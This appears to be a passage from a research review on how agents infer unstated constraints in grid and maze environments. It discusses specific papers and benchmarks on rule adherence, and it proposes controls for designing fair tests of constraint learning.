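This calculation assumes the learner is given each expert's ranking. The algorithm in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* has to infer the rankings as well. In the 6 by 6 grid where it inferred false constraints on unvisited cells, it received ten trajectories from the expert that preferred grass and ten from the one that preferred rock, but they were not labeled by expert.

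The paper explains why the map affects whether its algorithm adds a false ban. Like the greedy algorithm by Scobee and Sastry, it adds a ban only if doing so improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than a threshold. Banning a cell sharply raises the likelihood of the demonstrations if there are few pathways or the cell is a bottleneck on a good route, but hardly changes it if there are many alternatives or the cell is in a remote corner.

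Over 50 repetitions, the algorithm had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.96, so roughly one in eight of its bans was false. A version that assumed a single type of expert did almost as well, with 0.86 and 0.94, and the differences were much smaller than the variation between repetitions. Modelling two sets of preferences therefore added little in this experiment. Both versions received the same mixed demonstrations, so the experiment did not measure how much the second expert's routes helped.

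### Reaching the goal without identifying the obstacles

An agent can also be safe because it is uncertain. *The Free Inference Dimension* (Guedes and Haeusler, 2026) studies an agent that has several candidate maps and does not know which is correct. The maps are nested, so each denser map contains all the obstacles of the sparser ones. For each map, the agent has a table of the long-term reward of every action. It averages the tables and takes the action with the highest average.

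The labelled routes show why this works. Suppose the candidate constraints are no ban, {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, all equally likely, and that the penalty for a violation is 100 points. The agent loses one point per step and commits to a route at the start. The route through a is unsafe in three of the four candidates, so the agent would lose 4 points for steps and an average of 75 for violations, or 79 in total. The average loss is 56 on the route through b, 33 on the route through c and 10 on the unlabelled route. The agent therefore takes the unlabelled route, as it would for any penalty above 8, and avoids every label that might be forbidden without working out which ones are.

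Guedes and Haeusler call this free inference. They tested it on mazes from 10 by 5 to 100 by 50 cells, and measured density as the share of a base maze's obstacles that a map keeps. With 10 or 20 candidate maps, the agent never failed on the smallest grid and handled densities up to 0.6 or 0.7 on the others. With two candidates, the limit was 0.5 on the four largest grids.

Beyond the limit, the agent may enter an area that is free in every candidate but whose only exit is an obstacle in one of them. It does not use that exit, so it never collides but never reaches the goal. Guedes and Haeusler also removed routes directly by blocking some cells that were free in every candidate. With 2.5% of these cells blocked, 97% of the trials still met the criterion for success. The share fell to 20% with 10% of the cells blocked, and to zero with 17.5% blocked.

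The theory is less secure than the basic mechanism. Guedes and Haeusler only sketch the proofs of three results, including their generalisation bound, and state the others without proof. One of the unproved results is that the agent succeeds exactly when a "coherence score" is at least zero. They calculated the density limits from this score instead of counting collisions, so those limits depend on that result. In the successful cases they describe, the score is exactly zero. This can mean that two actions tie, and the theorem does not specify how the agent breaks ties. They also call a hybrid strategy optimal, but their theorem only puts an upper limit on its collisions and does not rule out a better strategy.

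The warning still applies to tests of constraint learning. If a map has a route that is safe under every plausible rule, a large penalty for violations and a vague idea of what might be unsafe are enough for an agent to achieve a perfect safety record.

Kim and colleagues regard full recovery as too strong a goal and would question whether this matters, because a learner only needs to know the rule where its tasks give it a reason to go. That is a good argument if the agent's tasks and map stay the same. But if the 10-step route closes for repairs, an agent that relied on it has no basis for choosing between a, b and c.

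### Fewer routes and slower learning

Removing routes can also make a task harder to learn, even if the agent cannot break the rule. Lenaers and van Otterlo (2021) tested this on a 3 by 3 grid in *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds*. The agent started in the top-left corner, earned 50 points for visiting the bottom-left corner, and finished in the top-right corner. In one version, a shield kept it out of the cell between the start and the bottom-left corner.

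With the shield, the agent had fewer states to explore, but it learned less well over 1,000 episodes. Lenaers and van Otterlo noticed that the shield left only one cell from which the agent could enter the rewarding corner, down from two. They conjecture that learning suffers when fewer paths lead to important states.

The experiment cannot confirm this, because the shield also lengthens the shortest complete run from 6 steps to 8. Even a perfect agent would therefore lose two points. The shield also forces the agent to start by moving next to the cell where the episode ends, which makes it easier to finish by accident before earning the reward. To isolate the effect of the number of routes, an experiment would have to keep the length of the best route constant.

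In tests of constraint learning, an agent may fail on a map with few routes because it never found the safe one. Researchers then cannot tell from the failure whether the agent had inferred the rule.

### Inability and disobedience

*Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles* (Potham, 2025) offers a way to separate these explanations. Its benchmark places language models in small MiniGrid environments and gives them one of three rules: never step on red tiles, never pick up a blue key, or always pick up a yellow ball before opening a door. Each rule has two kinds of scenario. In an avoidable conflict, a safe route to the goal exists, though it may be longer. In an unavoidable conflict, every route to the goal breaks the rule, for example because red tiles surround the goal.

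If every route to the goal breaks the rule, an agent that reaches the goal must have disobeyed. An agent that doesn't reach it may have obeyed or got lost. If at least one route follows the rule, only an agent that is both competent and obedient can reach the goal without breaking it. Potham also ran every scenario without the rule to see whether the models could do the task. With six models, the experiment had 1,440 episodes.

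In one scenario, red tiles blocked the direct path but there was a simple detour. The models reached the goal in 80% of episodes without the rule and in 14% with it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking obeyed the rules in 97% of episodes, but when it had a rule to follow, its success rate in avoidable conflicts fell from over 80% to 20%, a drop that its violation rate alone would not show.

Some of the obedience was clearly due to inability. Meta's Llama 4 Scout obeyed the rule about the blue key in 95% of episodes, and its sister model Maverick did so in 30%. Potham explains that Scout usually failed to pick things up, whereas Maverick could pick up the key and did. Every model always obeyed the rule about the yellow ball, which Potham attributes to the rule's positive wording. But an agent that never opens a door also obeys that rule, so the wording may not be the reason.

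The models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the design is still useful. Its main limitation here is that the prompt states the rule, so it tests whether an agent can plan around a rule it knows. An agent that had to infer the rule could also fail because it didn't infer it correctly. A test of inference should therefore run the same map under four conditions: no rule, a stated rule, a hidden rule with evidence about it, and a hidden rule with no evidence. The first condition shows whether the agent can reach the goal, and the second shows whether it can do so safely. The difference between the results of the last two shows how much the agent learned from the evidence.

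### Choosing where the expert starts and finishes

If a map leaves several constraints possible, a learner can ask for a more useful demonstration. After a run through a on the labelled map, the status of b and c is still unknown. The learner could ask the expert to travel between two points where the shortest route goes through b and the alternative is unlabelled. The expert's choice would show whether b is forbidden, and a similar request would do the same for c. These two requests would reduce the four possible constraints to one, whereas random starts and goals might keep producing runs through a.

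Qiu and colleagues do this for robots in continuous space. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the places where earlier demonstrations pressed against the edge of the unsafe region.
2. Draw several plausible constraints from it, and find the point on the edge of each where the uncertainty is greatest.
3. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should touch the edge near that point.
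4. Obtain the demonstration and add it to the data.

They compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. For a simulated quadcopter, the learned constraint classified 99.2% of sampled points correctly, compared with 94.2% for random choice. For three constraints on a simpler vehicle, accuracy was 99.6% to 100%, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random choice. These gaps are more significant than they look because most points are far from any constraint boundary and easy to classify. In the quadcopter test, the error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.8%.

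A solver produced the simulated demonstrations, so they were close to ideal. The algorithm may propose an unsafe start. One of its settings requires only a 30% probability that the start is safe, although the start must also be safe under the sampled constraint. A human expert could refuse to demonstrate from an unsafe start, and the refusal would be informative.

In the 5 by 5 grid used by Chou and colleagues, no choice of start and goal can tell the last two uncertain cells apart. To distinguish them, the designer would have to open a new path through just one of them.

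### What existing environments vary

No published suite appears to vary the number of routes deliberately to test constraint learning. Several generators ensure that at least one safe route exists but leave the number of routes to chance. *Lever* (2026) redraws its grids until there is a path without hazards. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* generates random grids and checks only that some policy can satisfy the limits.

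Other environments vary related properties. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) changes the number of rooms, which makes exploration harder. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) controls the number of junctions, dead ends and misleading branches in its mazes. These make it easier to get lost but don't add routes to the goal, since the maze algorithms it uses normally create no loops. *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) guarantees that each maze has exactly one solution, which makes answers easy to mark, but such a maze would be useless for inferring a constraint from an expert's choice of route.

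*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) comes closest to having a tool for selecting mazes by their number of routes. Its generator lists all the shortest paths through each maze, up to 50, so that it can accept any of them as correct. A designer could use the same search to select mazes, but it would also have to list longer routes and the labels on each route.

### Controls for a test

As in the converted Colour Bomb, the ban should be random and each step should have a cost. The labelled example and the experiments suggest six further controls:

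1. **Make every label decisive at least once.** For each label, include a start and goal for which a route carrying only that label is the shortest and a longer unlabelled route is open. With a, b and c, three such tasks identify all eight constraints.
2. **Separate the lengths.** The unlabelled route should be longer by more than the expert's usual error.
3. **Change the number of routes without changing anything else.** Keep the size of the grid and the length of the best permitted route the same.
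4. **Run simple agents for comparison.** Besides the agent trained on the reward alone, include one that knows the rule and one that always takes the safest-looking detour.
5. **Calculate the ceiling.** Before testing a learner, count the constraints that fit the evidence. If four remain, the learner should not lose marks for failing to pick the right one.
6. **Test on different routes.** Swap the labels between short and long routes, and close the unlabelled route in some of the tests.

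Maps with only one route reveal nothing about the constraint during learning, but afterwards they can show what the agent has learned. Suppose an agent that can either proceed or stop faces three maps, whose only routes carry a, b and c respectively. If it proceeds through a and c but stops before b, it is treating b as forbidden. The designer should also run each map without any rule, to check that an agent that stops could have reached the goal.
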